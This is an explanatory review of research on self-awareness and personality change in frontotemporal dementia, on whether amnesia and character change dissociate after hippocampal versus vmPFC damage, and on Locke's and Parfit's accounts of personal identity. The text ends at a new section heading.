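A man with bvFTD may stop hugging his children and ignore his wife's tears, yet still call himself an affectionate father. He may believe this. Many patients describe themselves much as their relatives remember them from before the illness, and do not seem to know that the description is out of date.

A 2025 review by Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, reports that up to 75% of people with frontotemporal dementia lack insight. The 1998 diagnostic criteria required loss of insight, but the 2011 criteria dropped this requirement. Studies that used the older criteria therefore included only patients whose doctors had already judged them to lack insight, so these studies can show what patients get wrong about themselves but not how common such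 errors are among all patients.

### Comparing a patient's description with a relative's

Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, used the older criteria. They gave a personality questionnaire to 12 people with bvFTD, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy people. Each person rated their own present personality. A close relative rated the person twice, once for the present and once for the time before the illness (or, for healthy people, before retirement or five years earlier). The questionnaire measures eight traits. On each trait, the average score is 50 and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60.

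The researchers subtracted each of the relative's ratings from the patient's own. A positive number means that the patient claimed more of the trait than the relative saw. These are the averages for the bvFTD group:

| Trait | Patient's rating minus relative's rating for now | Patient's rating minus relative's rating for before the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Aloof, introverted | −20.7 | 1.3 |
| Gregarious, extraverted | 18.8 | −2.6 |
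| Cold-hearted | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Unassured, submissive | −15.4 | 1.2 |
| Warm, agreeable | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Assured, dominant | 8.9 | −7.1 |
| Unassuming | −5.2 | −7.0 |
| Arrogant, calculating | 0.2 | −0.7 |

According to their relatives, the patients had become about 22 points more aloof, the largest change in any trait. The patients' own ratings showed almost none of this change.

Rankin and colleagues conclude that the patients' ratings fitted the past better on six of the eight traits. But they counted a trait as a tie if the two gaps were within two points of each other, which makes dominance (8.9 against 7.1) a tie too, so five is a safer count. Healthy people's ratings did not fit the past better on any trait.

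The Alzheimer's group's ratings of their own submissiveness and sociability were out of date, but their ratings of cold-heartedness and dominance fitted the present better, even though their dominance had fallen by about 17 points. Dementia therefore does not always prevent people from noticing that their personality has changed, even when it is a form that usually affects memory first.

*Social Mind Representation* (Ruby, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) provides evidence that patients' inaccurate self-descriptions don't come from misunderstanding the adjectives. The participants were 16 people with early bvFTD and 16 healthy people, each paired with a close relative. Everyone rated how well 60 adjectives described themselves and the other member of the pair. The patients described their relatives' personalities as accurately as healthy people did, but were much less accurate about their own.

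The patients may not have a specific problem with self-knowledge, even though they described their relatives more accurately than themselves. The relatives had probably changed little, so a description that was ten years out of date would still have been accurate. The patients may have stopped learning about anyone's personality, and been wrong only about themselves because they were the ones who had changed.

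A fairer test would ask patients about someone they met after falling ill. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports on K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who also described herself as she was before her illness. She knew her daughter's traits, but not those of a caregiver she had met two and a half years earlier. K.R. therefore seems to have had trouble learning about people in general, though her case may not be a good guide to bvFTD.

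Ruby and colleagues also presented 60 everyday situations, such as being late for an appointment, and asked people to choose their likely reaction from three adjectives. The patients were poor at predicting both their own reactions and their relatives'. But patients who were inaccurate about their own reactions were not especially inaccurate about their own traits, so insight does not seem to be a single ability.

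### Overrating one's own concern for others

Sollberger and colleagues studied insight into empathic concern in a group that included 28 people with bvFTD, 16 with the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, and 19 healthy people. They calculated each participant's discrepancy score by subtracting an informant's rating of the participant's present concern from the participant's own rating.

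Informants gave the bvFTD patients an average of 21.0 points, and the patients gave themselves 26.8, an average discrepancy of 5.8. Informants gave healthy people 28.8, and healthy people gave themselves 28.0, a discrepancy of −0.8. The patients were therefore nearly eight points less caring than healthy people in the informants' ratings, but only about one point less caring in their own. The semantic-variant patients overrated themselves even more, by 7.7 points.

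Vanity could also explain such a discrepancy, so the researchers checked whether patients were describing their past selves. They compared patients' self-ratings with informants' ratings of the patients' concern before the illness. The average difference was only 0.25 points for the bvFTD and semantic-variant patients combined.

The match is much less close for individual patients. These differences had a standard deviation of 6.1, so if they follow a bell curve, about a third of the patients were more than six points from their premorbid level.

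The average match could also arise without any patient drawing on old knowledge of himself. Most people think of themselves as reasonably caring, and most patients were reasonably caring before they fell ill, so the group's average would match its past if every patient gave the answer an ordinary person would give. Researchers could test this by checking whether patients who had always been rather cold still call themselves cold.

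The study by Rankin and colleagues suggests that patients flattering themselves is only part of the explanation. Patients described themselves as somewhat warmer and less cold-hearted than their relatives remembered, but also as less assured. The relatives' ratings may be biased too, since an exhausted carer may judge the patient too harshly.

### Whether patients think they have changed

Someone can misjudge his present personality but still realise that it has changed. Saxon, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, compared how much change patients and their informants reported. They used the 2011 criteria, so they did not select patients for poor insight. The table gives the median change in 15 people with bvFTD, with higher numbers meaning that the problem had become worse:

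| Problem | Patients' reports | Informants' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 1 | 38 |
| Disinhibition | 0 | 19 |
| Poor executive function | 8 | 41 |

The typical patient reported almost no increase in apathy and none in disinhibition. Exceptions included a patient who reported a 29-point increase in apathy. The gap between patients' and informants' reports was smaller for eight people who had both frontotemporal dementia and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease. They reported a median increase in apathy of 9 points, compared with 26.5 from their informants, but the group was too small to show whether their insight was better.

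### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose a man who used to be kind laughs when his wife slips on the ice, and she is hurt by it. That evening he tells a doctor that he is a kind husband. Researchers have proposed several reasons why he might say this:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| His self-knowledge no longer updates | He may remember the incident, but it does not alter his general view of himself | He is right about traits that have stayed the same and out of date about any that have changed, including for the better |
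| His errors carry no emotional weight | He sees that he upset her but does not mind | He can admit that he behaved unkindly, but without embarrassment |
| He has lost the concepts he needs | He no longer understands what makes laughing at her unkind | He misjudges kindness in other people too, and his self-rating need not match his past |

The ratings best fit a failure to update the self-image, because patients' descriptions resemble their past selves and they report little change. Sollberger and colleagues also found that patients whose concern had changed more tended to overrate it more, with a correlation of .68 in magnitude. A fixed self-image would produce this pattern. If a man's concern falls from 27 to 21 but he still rates himself 27, he has lost six points and overrates himself by six. If it falls to 15, both figures are 12. However, the change and the overrating are both calculated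 from the same informant's rating of the patient's present concern, so they would be correlated to some extent anyway.

Mograbi, Huntley and Critchley (2021), in *Self-awareness in Dementia*, describe a theory that could explain how people normally update their view of themselves. In this theory, the brain predicts what will happen and uses any mismatch with what does happen to improve later predictions. A man who thinks he is good company expects his guests to enjoy his jokes. If they fall silent, the mismatch should eventually change his opinion of himself. Ruby and colleagues suggest that poor perspective-taking blocks this correction in bvFTD, because a patient who cannot see himself as his guests do does not notice the mismatch.

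Failed updating does not explain every case of poor insight in dementia. Juskenaite and colleagues cite a study of early Alzheimer's disease in which patients' descriptions of themselves did not match their relatives' descriptions of them, either as they were now or as they had been in the past. These patients also reported about as much change over ten years as healthy people did, so they had not simply kept an old self-image.

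Some experimental evidence supports the idea that errors have no emotional effect on patients. *Who am I?* (El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière, 2022) describes two studies of people with frontotemporal disease. In one, patients flinched at a sudden loud noise as much as healthy people did, but showed much less self-consciousness about their reaction. In the other, participants sang karaoke alone and then watched a film of themselves singing. Patients showed less embarrassment and weaker bodily reactions.

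If this were the whole explanation, though, patients would admit to having changed and not care. Some do seem to be like this, including the offenders in the Swedish brain bank study who could say that their behaviour was inappropriate. But most of the patients Saxon and colleagues tested reported hardly any change. El Haj and colleagues also mention a study in which patients monitored their own errors poorly during a task, so they may not notice some of their errors.

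Weak emotion is more convincing as a cause of patients' failure to update their self-image than as an alternative explanation. People remember an embarrassing evening and try to behave differently next time partly because the embarrassment was unpleasant. If a patient sees his guests fall silent but feels nothing, he has less reason to think about what the silence implies about him.

Lost concepts probably matter more when the disease affects the temporal lobes. Patients with the semantic variant overrated their concern the most. Across the patients and healthy people Sollberger and colleagues analysed, overrating was associated with shrinkage near the front of the temporal lobes, mainly on the right. When the researchers adjusted for diagnosis and for how much each person's concern had changed, the association remained in only one area on the right, and only at a more lenient statistical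 threshold. These regions support semantic memory, which may include knowledge of one's own traits, so the finding is also compatible with failed updating.

If patients lack insight because they have lost particular knowledge, they should be least aware of problems in the area where they have lost it. Luzzi, Prata and Gainotti (2025), in *Defective Awareness of Person-Recognition Disorders Through Face, Voice and Name*, asked people with semantic dementia whether they had noticed any difficulty recognising famous people, and compared their answers with test results. Patients with mainly right-sided disease were more often unaware of trouble with faces than those with mainly left-sided disease, but the groups did not differ significantly for voices or names. This fits the prediction, though the study was small and did not cover character.

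*Theory of mind impairments in patients with semantic dementia* reports a result that lost concepts do not explain so well. Its patients had trouble understanding other people's feelings and thoughts. They stayed aware of their difficulty with feelings into the moderate stage of the disease, but not of their difficulty with thoughts. A person can therefore lose some understanding of emotions and still know that something is wrong. Lost concepts are also unlikely to explain the results of Ruby and colleagues, whose patients used the same adjectives accurately to describe their relatives.

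### Answering "Who am I?"

Rating scales supply the words, so they cannot show what patients would say about themselves unprompted. El Haj and colleagues gave 13 people with bvFTD and 15 healthy people one minute to produce as many statements as they could beginning with "I am". The average numbers were:

| Type of statement | Example | bvFTD | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | "I am tall" | 2.00 | 2.73 |
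| Social | "I am retired" | 2.00 | 2.87 |
| Psychological | "I am kind" | 1.77 | 3.13 |
| All | – | 5.77 | 8.73 |

El Haj and colleagues interpret the shortage of self-statements as a weakened sense of self. A simpler explanation is that patients produce fewer words of any kind when timed. When asked for words beginning with P, they produced 9.53 in a minute, compared with 17.73 for healthy people, and those who produced more words also tended to make more statements about themselves. The patients made 66% as many self-statements as healthy people but produced only 54% as many words beginning with P, so they had no more difficulty when the subject was themselves.

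The task also counted statements without checking them, so a patient who said "I am kind" scored a point even if his family disagreed. Patients seldom made statements beginning with "I was", and the researchers left these out. Their rarity fits the idea that patients do not recognise their old traits as belonging to the past, but it is weak evidence because the instructions asked for statements beginning with "I am".

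### K.C., who knew he had changed

The Canadian patient K.C. had severe amnesia, but his self-knowledge was no more out of date than that of a person with bvFTD. It should have been more out of date if people kept their self-knowledge current by remembering what they had recently done. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides, along with tissue in several other regions, and he could not recall a single event from his life. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) reports that he scored below the first percentile when asked to recall a story after a delay.

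K.C.'s personality had also changed, though his injuries were too widespread to show that hippocampal damage was the cause. Once an outgoing thrill-seeker, he became quiet and reserved, though he was still polite and friendly. More than ten years after the accident, Endel Tulving asked him to rate himself on a list of traits, and asked his mother to rate him both as he was then and as he had been before the accident. K.C.'s ratings agreed with his mother's view of his present personality, not his past one (Tulving, 1993). Rathbone et al. (2009) note that he rated himself accurately on two occasions. He could also describe his earlier personality.

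Tulving concluded that K.C. had updated his semantic memory of himself without remembering any of the events that showed he had changed. Yet he was poor at learning other facts about his own life. On a test of such facts, he scored 16 out of 21 for childhood but only 8 for recent years. He may have learned his new traits because he saw evidence of them every day for a decade, whereas he came across many other facts only a few times.

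Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that he may not have needed to learn them. A person asked whether he is adventurous can consult his general knowledge of himself, recall something adventurous he did, or imagine being offered a parachute jump and notice whether it appeals to him. The last method, which they call "introspective computation", does not rely on stored memories of himself. They support the idea with the case of D.B., who lost his episodic memory and some of his general knowledge after his heart stopped. He and his daughter gave similar ratings of his personality, but not of hers. By contrast, the patients of Ruby and colleagues could describe their relatives but not themselves.

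To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test someone soon after his personality changed, before he had time to learn about the change. If he could already describe his new personality accurately, he would probably be using his imagination.

Juskenaite and colleagues think patients with dementia can still imagine what they would do, but fail to see how other people would judge it. If so, the man who laughed at his wife would correctly predict that he would laugh again, and still call himself kind. This may be true of some patients, but those tested by Ruby and colleagues also wrongly predicted how they would react, so failing to see how others would judge their behaviour cannot be their only problem.

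K.C.'s case shows that a person can know his present character with almost no episodic memory. Many people with bvFTD remember far more of the past week than K.C. could, but these memories do not correct their view of themselves. Davidson and colleagues reported that K.C. could still work out what other people thought and felt, which may be a relevant difference. He could have learned about himself from the way people treated him, even though he forgot each conversation.

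The comparison has limits, since K.C. was one man and his mother may have often told him what he was like. Being quiet is also easier to admit than being cold. And his personality had been stable for years, whereas a person with bvFTD keeps changing. But continuing change cannot be the only reason for poor insight, because the seven patients with vmPFC damage whom Barrash and colleagues studied in 2000 also strikingly lacked insight, though they did not have a progressive dementia.

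## Whether amnesia and character change form a double dissociation

Patients with vmPFC damage or early bvFTD can change in character while keeping much of their memory. A double dissociation would also require people with hippocampal amnesia to keep their character.

### What a double dissociation can prove

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Some monkeys with temporal lobe damage had trouble learning to tell objects apart by sight but not by touch, and Teuber pointed out that sight might just be the more vulnerable ability. To show that the damage specifically affected vision, researchers would have to find another lesion that impaired touch about as severely and spared sight.

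In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Tim Shallice insisted on comparing the patients with each other on each task. Suppose Ann scores 40 for memory and 60 for tact, while Ben scores 90 for memory and 80 for tact. Ann's lower score is for memory and Ben's is for tact, but Ben scores higher than Ann on both, so he may just have milder damage. For a double dissociation, Ann would have to score higher than Ben on tact.

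Even then, the two abilities might not belong to separate systems. Damage to the visual cortex can leave a blind area in the upper or lower half of what a person sees, depending on which part is damaged. Yet both parts belong to a single system that works in much the same way throughout.

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that a single process can also produce a double dissociation if it helps with one task and hinders another. Strong coffee, for example, may help a tired person press a button quickly but make it harder to thread a needle. Two tired people who differ only in how much coffee they drank could therefore each beat the other on one task.

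A double dissociation between memory and character would be good evidence that they depend on partly different processes. It would not prove that they are independent, or that each depends on a single brain region.

### The evidence for each group

The table compares people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides and people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. The character scores are average changes in relatives' ratings, and a higher number means the problem became worse.

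| Damage | Memory for events | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Impaired: 33.0 episodic details in an interview, against 51.3 in healthy people | Changed: more easily overwhelmed (2.4) and dependent (2.0), but hardly more irritable (0.2) |
| vmPFC | Mixed: normal detail about a single moment, but much less about a whole event | Changed: more irritable (2.1) and inappropriate in their emotions (2.3), but only slightly more easily overwhelmed (0.6) |

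A clean double dissociation would have "spared" in two of the four cells, but this table has it in none.

How well vmPFC patients remember past events depends on what researchers ask them to recall. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a study in which people recounted one moment they chose from a past event. Patients with vmPFC damage gave as much detail as healthy people, while patients with damage in and around the hippocampus could not describe such moments vividly. In another study, people had to describe a whole event lasting up to several hours, and vmPFC patients recalled far less than healthy people did. They may be able to picture one scene from a wedding but have trouble recalling how the day unfolded.

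The vmPFC row also combines separate studies, so it does not show that the same patients had this memory and this character.

### Moral dilemmas after hippocampal damage

McCormick and colleagues gave their five men with hippocampal damage the 50 scenarios that Koenigs and colleagues had used with vmPFC patients. Eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence also took part. In one non-moral scenario, a farm worker could steer a machine towards a larger crop of turnips. In one of the hardest moral scenarios, a submarine was running out of oxygen, and the captain could save the crew only by shooting a man who was already dying. The table shows how often each group said they would perform the action:

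| Type of scenario | Hippocampal patients | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low conflict | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high conflict | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The patients followed the stories well enough to answer normally on the first three types. But when harming one person would save others, they said yes to an average of between four and five of the 13 scenarios, compared with eight or nine for healthy men. The six vmPFC patients in the earlier study had said yes 70.5% of the time.

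When asked how they had decided, most of the hippocampal patients described a gut feeling against harming anyone. Healthy men reported a similar horror, but then thought about the lives they would save. They also pictured saving those lives in more detail than other scenes, which most patients did not. McCormick and colleagues think that imagining the benefits normally helps people overcome their first reaction. Hippocampal damage makes it hard to imagine scenes, so these patients follow their first reaction. Patients with vmPFC damage may neither imagine the scene nor feel the horror, so they consider only the number of survivors.

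Forgetting could also explain part of the difference. Healthy men worked out rules during the experiment, such as allowing the sacrifice of someone who was already fatally wounded. A man who cannot remember the earlier dilemmas must treat each one as new and has little chance to develop such a rule.

The patients' skin conductance was higher than the healthy men's for every type of scenario. The gap was 0.69 on the study's scale for the hardest moral dilemmas and 0.54 for choices such as the one about turnips, so most of the extra arousal had nothing to do with morality. The patients may have been nervous about being tested, and their higher skin conductance may not support the idea that emotion overwhelmed them.

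### How far the two groups really differ

McCormick and colleagues describe the hippocampal and vmPFC patients as having opposite approaches to moral decisions. The hippocampal patients said yes 33.8% of the time and the vmPFC patients 70.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the comparison involved only 11 people, and different researchers tested the two groups about a decade apart. The healthy men in the newer study said yes almost as often as the vmPFC patients in the older one.

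The healthy people in the old study evidently said yes much less often than those in the new one. The vmPFC patients' rate of 70.5% corresponds to odds of about 2.4, which was 4.7 times the odds for the healthy people. The healthy people's odds were therefore about 0.5, a rate of roughly 34%. That is almost exactly the rate of the hippocampal patients, who would have looked normal beside them. The vmPFC patients would have looked nearly normal beside the healthy people in the new study.

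Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, also found that amnesic patients were less willing than healthy people to endorse a harmful act that would do more good than harm. The patients rated the acts as more emotionally intense, too.

An earlier study by Carl Craver and other researchers had found no such reluctance in people with amnesia. McCormick and colleagues suggested that asking what was morally acceptable, as that study did, provoked less emotion than asking "Would you?" Verfaellie and colleagues found that a more personal wording made no difference to either group. Amygdala damage may be a better explanation. The one patient in their study who did not share the reluctance had such damage on both sides, and some of Craver's patients may have had it too.

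Memory loss therefore probably affects some moral decisions. But the two groups' opposite answers to moral dilemmas are not a double dissociation between memory and character, because both groups answer abnormally on the same task. A single factor, such as how strongly the thought of harm affects a person, could shift the answers in either direction, much as Dunn and Kirsner warned.

### What relatives noticed

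Close relatives of the five men with hippocampal damage rated them on the Iowa Scales. Besides becoming easily overwhelmed and dependent, the men had lost stamina and initiative and withdrawn from other people, with an average change of 1.8 points on each scale. The men themselves most often said that they had become more emotional and more nervous in company. Their relatives' ratings supported this, but the men scored normally on a questionnaire about anxiety and depression.

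McCormick and colleagues compared these changes with the published ratings of the seven vmPFC patients from Barrash and colleagues' 2000 study. Irritability and inappropriate emotion increased more after vmPFC damage, while the tendency to be easily overwhelmed increased more after hippocampal damage. The groups did not differ significantly on most of the other scales, including insensitivity and impulsivity, but there were too few patients to conclude that both groups had changed equally.

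The two sets of ratings also came from different scales. Relatives of the vmPFC patients had rated the amount of change directly on a five-point scale, instead of giving separate ratings for before and after. A two-point change may not mean the same thing on both scales.

McCormick and colleagues compared the groups on 24 traits, without correcting for the number of tests, and found three significant differences. If the groups were identical, about one comparison in 20, or one or two of the 24, should still come out as significant by chance. A simple correction would require a p-value below about .002 for each trait, and the strongest result, for irritability, had a p-value of .007. The difference in irritability is plausible, but a larger study needs to confirm it.

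The same rating can also have different causes. A man with amnesia may not start a task because he has forgotten he meant to do it, while a man with vmPFC damage may remember the task but feel no motivation. Both would receive a high score for lack of initiative. Some of the changes after hippocampal damage may be understandable reactions to memory loss, since anyone who could not remember meeting the people at a party might become nervous and want to leave.

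### H.M.'s preserved manner

People who worked with H.M. say he kept his courtesy, humour and values. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, recalls that he would say "Knock on wood" and tap his own head. When he could not find an answer, he would say he was having an argument with himself. Asked how he felt about all the tests, he replied, "What they find out about me helps them to help other people." Corkin also wrote that he had high moral standards in his personal conduct.

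These observations span many years, so they are good evidence that a person can be considerate and principled while forming almost no new episodic memories. They are weaker evidence that H.M.'s character had not changed, because Corkin, like Bigelow with Gage, had not known her patient before the damage, and H.M. may have behaved differently at home than in the laboratory. The operation also removed tissue from the amygdala on both sides, which may have contributed to his calm manner.

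The Canadian patient D.A. developed severe amnesia in 1993 after herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. Davidson and colleagues report that he has retained a warm, sociable personality and jokes to cover his memory lapses. His scans showed tissue loss in the hippocampus, amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex. K.C., by contrast, went from outgoing to reserved after his accident. Neither man's damage was confined to the hippocampus, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of hippocampal damage. Still, D.A.'s case shows that severe amnesia need not make a person cold or withdrawn.

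### Empathy without new memories

In *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* (2013), Beadle, Tranel and colleagues studied three people whose hippocampi had been damaged by events such as a cardiac arrest. Relatives of patients with such damage had told the researchers that the patients had become less compassionate and less able to understand other people. The three patients and three matched healthy people completed several empathy questionnaires, including the Interpersonal Reactivity Index.

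The patients rated their perspective taking at 14.7 out of 28, against 22.0 for the healthy people. The scores for empathic concern were closer, at 20.3 against 23.0, and the difference was not significant. Two other measures of emotional response also showed no significant difference, while on a third the patients scored much lower, with a borderline p-value.

Three people per group is very few for a statistical test. The patients all had lower perspective-taking scores than the healthy people, which Beadle and colleagues report as significant. But six different scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate the high scores from the low ones completely, so a complete separation in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten. The healthy people may also have been unusually empathic. Older adults in an earlier study averaged 17.7 for perspective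 taking and 20.8 for concern, and the patients' concern scores were hardly different from that second average.

Relatives also rated two of the patients. Patient 1846, a woman, received 7 for perspective taking and 16 for concern, both lower than her own ratings. Patient 2363, a man, received 25 for concern, higher than the healthy people's average rating of themselves. Nobody rated the patients as they had been before the damage, so the scores cannot show how much either had changed.

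In a second experiment, the same two patients listened to a recording in which a man said it was the anniversary of his son's death. Neither reported more sympathy or compassion than after a recording of everyday conversation, although their matched healthy partners did. Both patients did report feeling sadder after hearing about the death, so the story seems to have moved them, even though they didn't describe what they felt as compassion.

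The patients later read notes from two supposed opponents and divided $10 with each of them. One opponent wrote about running errands, and the other about being diagnosed with a dangerous skin cancer. Seven healthy people gave an average of $4.14 to the person who wrote about errands and $5.71 to the person with cancer. Patient 1846 gave $4 both times, and patient 2363 gave $6 both times.

The other person's suffering did not change what either amnesic patient gave. This was not simple selfishness, since patient 2363 gave both opponents more than healthy people gave the opponent with cancer. Patients with vmPFC damage have also failed to give more to someone who was suffering, so this result does not distinguish amnesic patients from them. It may also not be typical of amnesia, because it comes from only two amnesic patients, whose results were about one standard deviation from the healthy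 average.

### When understanding people depends on remembering them

The two groups do differ on some tests of social understanding. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that people with hippocampal damage can tell when a character holds a false belief or has made a tactless remark. Patients with vmPFC damage often miss tactless remarks. People with hippocampal damage may be able to pass such tests using general knowledge of how people react, since the characters are strangers.

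Knowing what a particular friend feels can require memories of that friend. The same review describes a patient with amnesia since childhood who could work out what strangers were experiencing but had difficulty doing so for people the patient knew. Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, give the example of pouring wine for everyone at a dinner party, regardless of each guest's preferences. A host who has forgotten that a guest has stopped drinking may do this out of kindness.

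Healthy people also seem to draw on their own past when they empathise. In *EEG and fMRI evidence for autobiographical memory reactivation in empathy*, Meconi, Linde-Domingo and colleagues (2021) asked students to rate their empathy for people in situations, some of which the students had been through themselves. The students reported more empathy when they had shared the experience. In an experiment with 28 students, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found patterns associated with memories of those experiences as the students prepared their ratings.

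This shows that people use such memories, but not that they need them. Someone who has never broken an arm can still feel sorry for a person who has. Meconi and colleagues write that in the few available studies of amnesia, cognitive empathy was intact or only mildly impaired, which suggests that general knowledge can often substitute for these memories.

### Friendships that amnesia weakens

Amnesia can disrupt a friendship even if the patient cares as much as before. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks a friend, "How's your father?" and has to be reminded that the father died last year. The question is as hurtful as some of the remarks that vmPFC patients make, but the patient asks it out of friendly interest and does not remember the death.

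Davidson and colleagues used a questionnaire to compare the social lives of K.C. and D.A. with those of 20 healthy men. K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife answered for them. K.C. had five close relationships and D.A. had six, within the healthy men's range of two to 22. But about 80% of these relationships were with close family, compared with 49% for healthy men. K.C. had made no close friends in the three decades since his accident, and D.A. had made only one in two decades. These differences were not statistically significant, though both men took part in far fewer social activities than usual.

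H.C., a 23-year-old woman with amnesia since infancy, had seven close relationships and was engaged. It may have helped that she was outgoing, her family was supportive and nobody had to adjust to a sudden change in her. Davidson and colleagues also mention Angie, who married after developing severe amnesia. Patient 1846, whose relative rated her empathy very low, is another of the more socially successful patients in the literature.

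The size of a patient's social circle is a poor measure of character. H.M. lost his friends after his operation, but in his nursing home he and certain other residents came to prefer each other's company. He may have still wanted company but lost the ability to maintain friendships.

### Gambling and waiting for a reward

Amnesic patients can make poor decisions without being reckless. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (Gupta, Duff and others, 2009) reports that people with hippocampal damage did not learn to prefer the good decks in the Iowa Gambling Task, even when they could choose the next card without a delay. Patients with vmPFC damage tend to favour the risky decks, but these patients had no preference for any deck, as one would expect of people who cannot keep track of what each has paid.

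Other evidence suggests this failure is not inevitable. In *Emotion-based learning*, Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014) review research on the gambling task and conclude that complex emotion-based learning can survive profound amnesia. A patient might therefore come to feel uneasy about a deck without remembering why. Because the results conflict, how much episodic memory the task requires remains uncertain.

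Memory may also affect decisions that don't involve gambling. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* reports that, compared with 14 healthy people, six amnesic patients had abnormal timing in value-based choices.

The groups differ more clearly when choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later. Offered £5 today or £15 in a week, for example, a person with vmPFC damage is more likely than a healthy person to take the £5. People with hippocampal damage are generally as willing to wait as healthy people, even though they struggle to imagine their own future.

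Healthy people become more willing to wait for money if they first picture spending it, for instance on a trip to the theatre in two months. People with hippocampal damage seem to keep their ordinary level of patience, but picturing the spending does not increase it.

### Which parts of character need memory

Memory and character as a whole do not form a double dissociation, because hippocampal damage can affect both, and vmPFC damage does not always spare memory. The evidence for a double dissociation is better for narrower abilities. Patients with vmPFC damage can describe a single past moment better than people with hippocampal amnesia can, but they are worse at waiting for a larger reward and at recognising a tactless remark. Each group therefore does better than the other on at least one task, as Shallice required. Patients with vmPFC damage are probably also worse at keeping an even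 temper, although the evidence for this, from relatives' ratings, is weaker.

H.M.'s case suggests that values and courtesy can also survive severe amnesia, but the results on concern for other people are too few and too inconsistent to show whether it does. Questionnaire scores for empathic concern were close to normal, but the stories of bereavement and cancer did not have their usual effect on the two patients who heard and read them. Relatives' ratings of insensitivity to others also did not clearly differ between the hippocampal and vmPFC groups.

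Some traits require memory by definition. Being reliable includes remembering what one has promised, and being a loyal friend includes knowing what the friend has been through. A man who forgets that he agreed to drive his neighbour to hospital has become less reliable, even if he is as willing to help as ever. He also cannot be grateful for a particular favour or forgive a particular wrong if he does not know about it.

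A written reminder can restore some of this. H.C. organises her social life with her smartphone, and a note on the door might get the forgetful man to his neighbour's house on Friday. Reminders are less likely to help when motivation is missing. In the effort experiment by Lockwood and colleagues, vmPFC patients did less for a stranger than healthy people did, although the task hardly depended on long-term memory.

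## Whether a person with a changed character is still the same person

The question "Is he still the same person?" can mean different things. Suppose a man with bvFTD remembers his wedding, the births of his children and yesterday's lunch, but no longer cares how his family feels. His wife says that the man she married is gone. A philosopher might ask whether one person has existed throughout the marriage. A doctor or a judge must make practical decisions, such as whether to follow the wishes he expressed before the illness, or whether to blame him for what he does now.

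"Same" can mean exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or one and the same person, which they call numerical identity. Identical twins may be exactly alike, but they are two people. A woman of 70 may have little in common with the girl she was at seven, but she and the girl are one person. A wife who says her husband is no longer the same after his character has changed could be right in the qualitative sense, even if he is numerically the same person she married.

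### Locke's memory criterion

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. In his view, a person's identity reaches as far back as his consciousness of his past actions and thoughts, which many readers take to mean his memory of them. Locke distinguished this from being the same man, which requires only the same living body. If Socrates awake knew nothing of what Socrates asleep had thought, they would be one man but two persons. Punishing the waking Socrates for the sleeping one's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

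By this standard, the husband with bvFTD is the same person as before, despite his loss of concern, because he remembers his earlier life as his own. K.C. could not recall any event from his life, so he would be a different person after his motorcycle accident, though the same man. That is hard to accept, since he still knew many facts about his childhood.

Locke also wrote that a person must be able to recall a past action "with the same consciousness it had of it at first". The husband may remember comforting his wife but feel none of his old tenderness. If "the same consciousness" included feelings, he would fail Locke's test. But then anyone whose grief had faded would also be a different person, so Locke more plausibly meant awareness that the action was one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, scholars disagree about almost every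 aspect of his account, including whether it concerns what makes someone the same person or only how we judge it.

### Parfit's wider criterion

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit described psychological links between a person at one time and a person at another. These links include dispositions, attitudes, personality and preferences as well as memory, as Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu explain in *The moral self and moral duties* (2020). Parfit called these direct links "connectedness", which can be stronger or weaker. "Continuity" consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A person today and a person tomorrow are strongly connected if they share at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next.

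The distinction matters for a disease that progresses slowly. The husband with bvFTD is almost exactly like he was the day before, and the same was true on each earlier day. The chain of connections may therefore run unbroken back to his wedding, even though he now shares far fewer traits with the man he was then. Gage's accident broke many connections at once, but he kept his language, his skills and much of his memory, so probably well over half survived. Each man would then count as the same person after the change, though less closely connected to his earlier self. Parfit thought this connection mattered more than strict identity, so his theory can account for the wife's sense of loss without implying that her husband has ceased to exist.

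However, counting links does not explain why losing his kindness should matter more to her than losing, say, his taste in music and his interest in chess. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* criticises theories of psychological continuity for not properly accounting for such differences between traits.

### When a relative seems like a stranger

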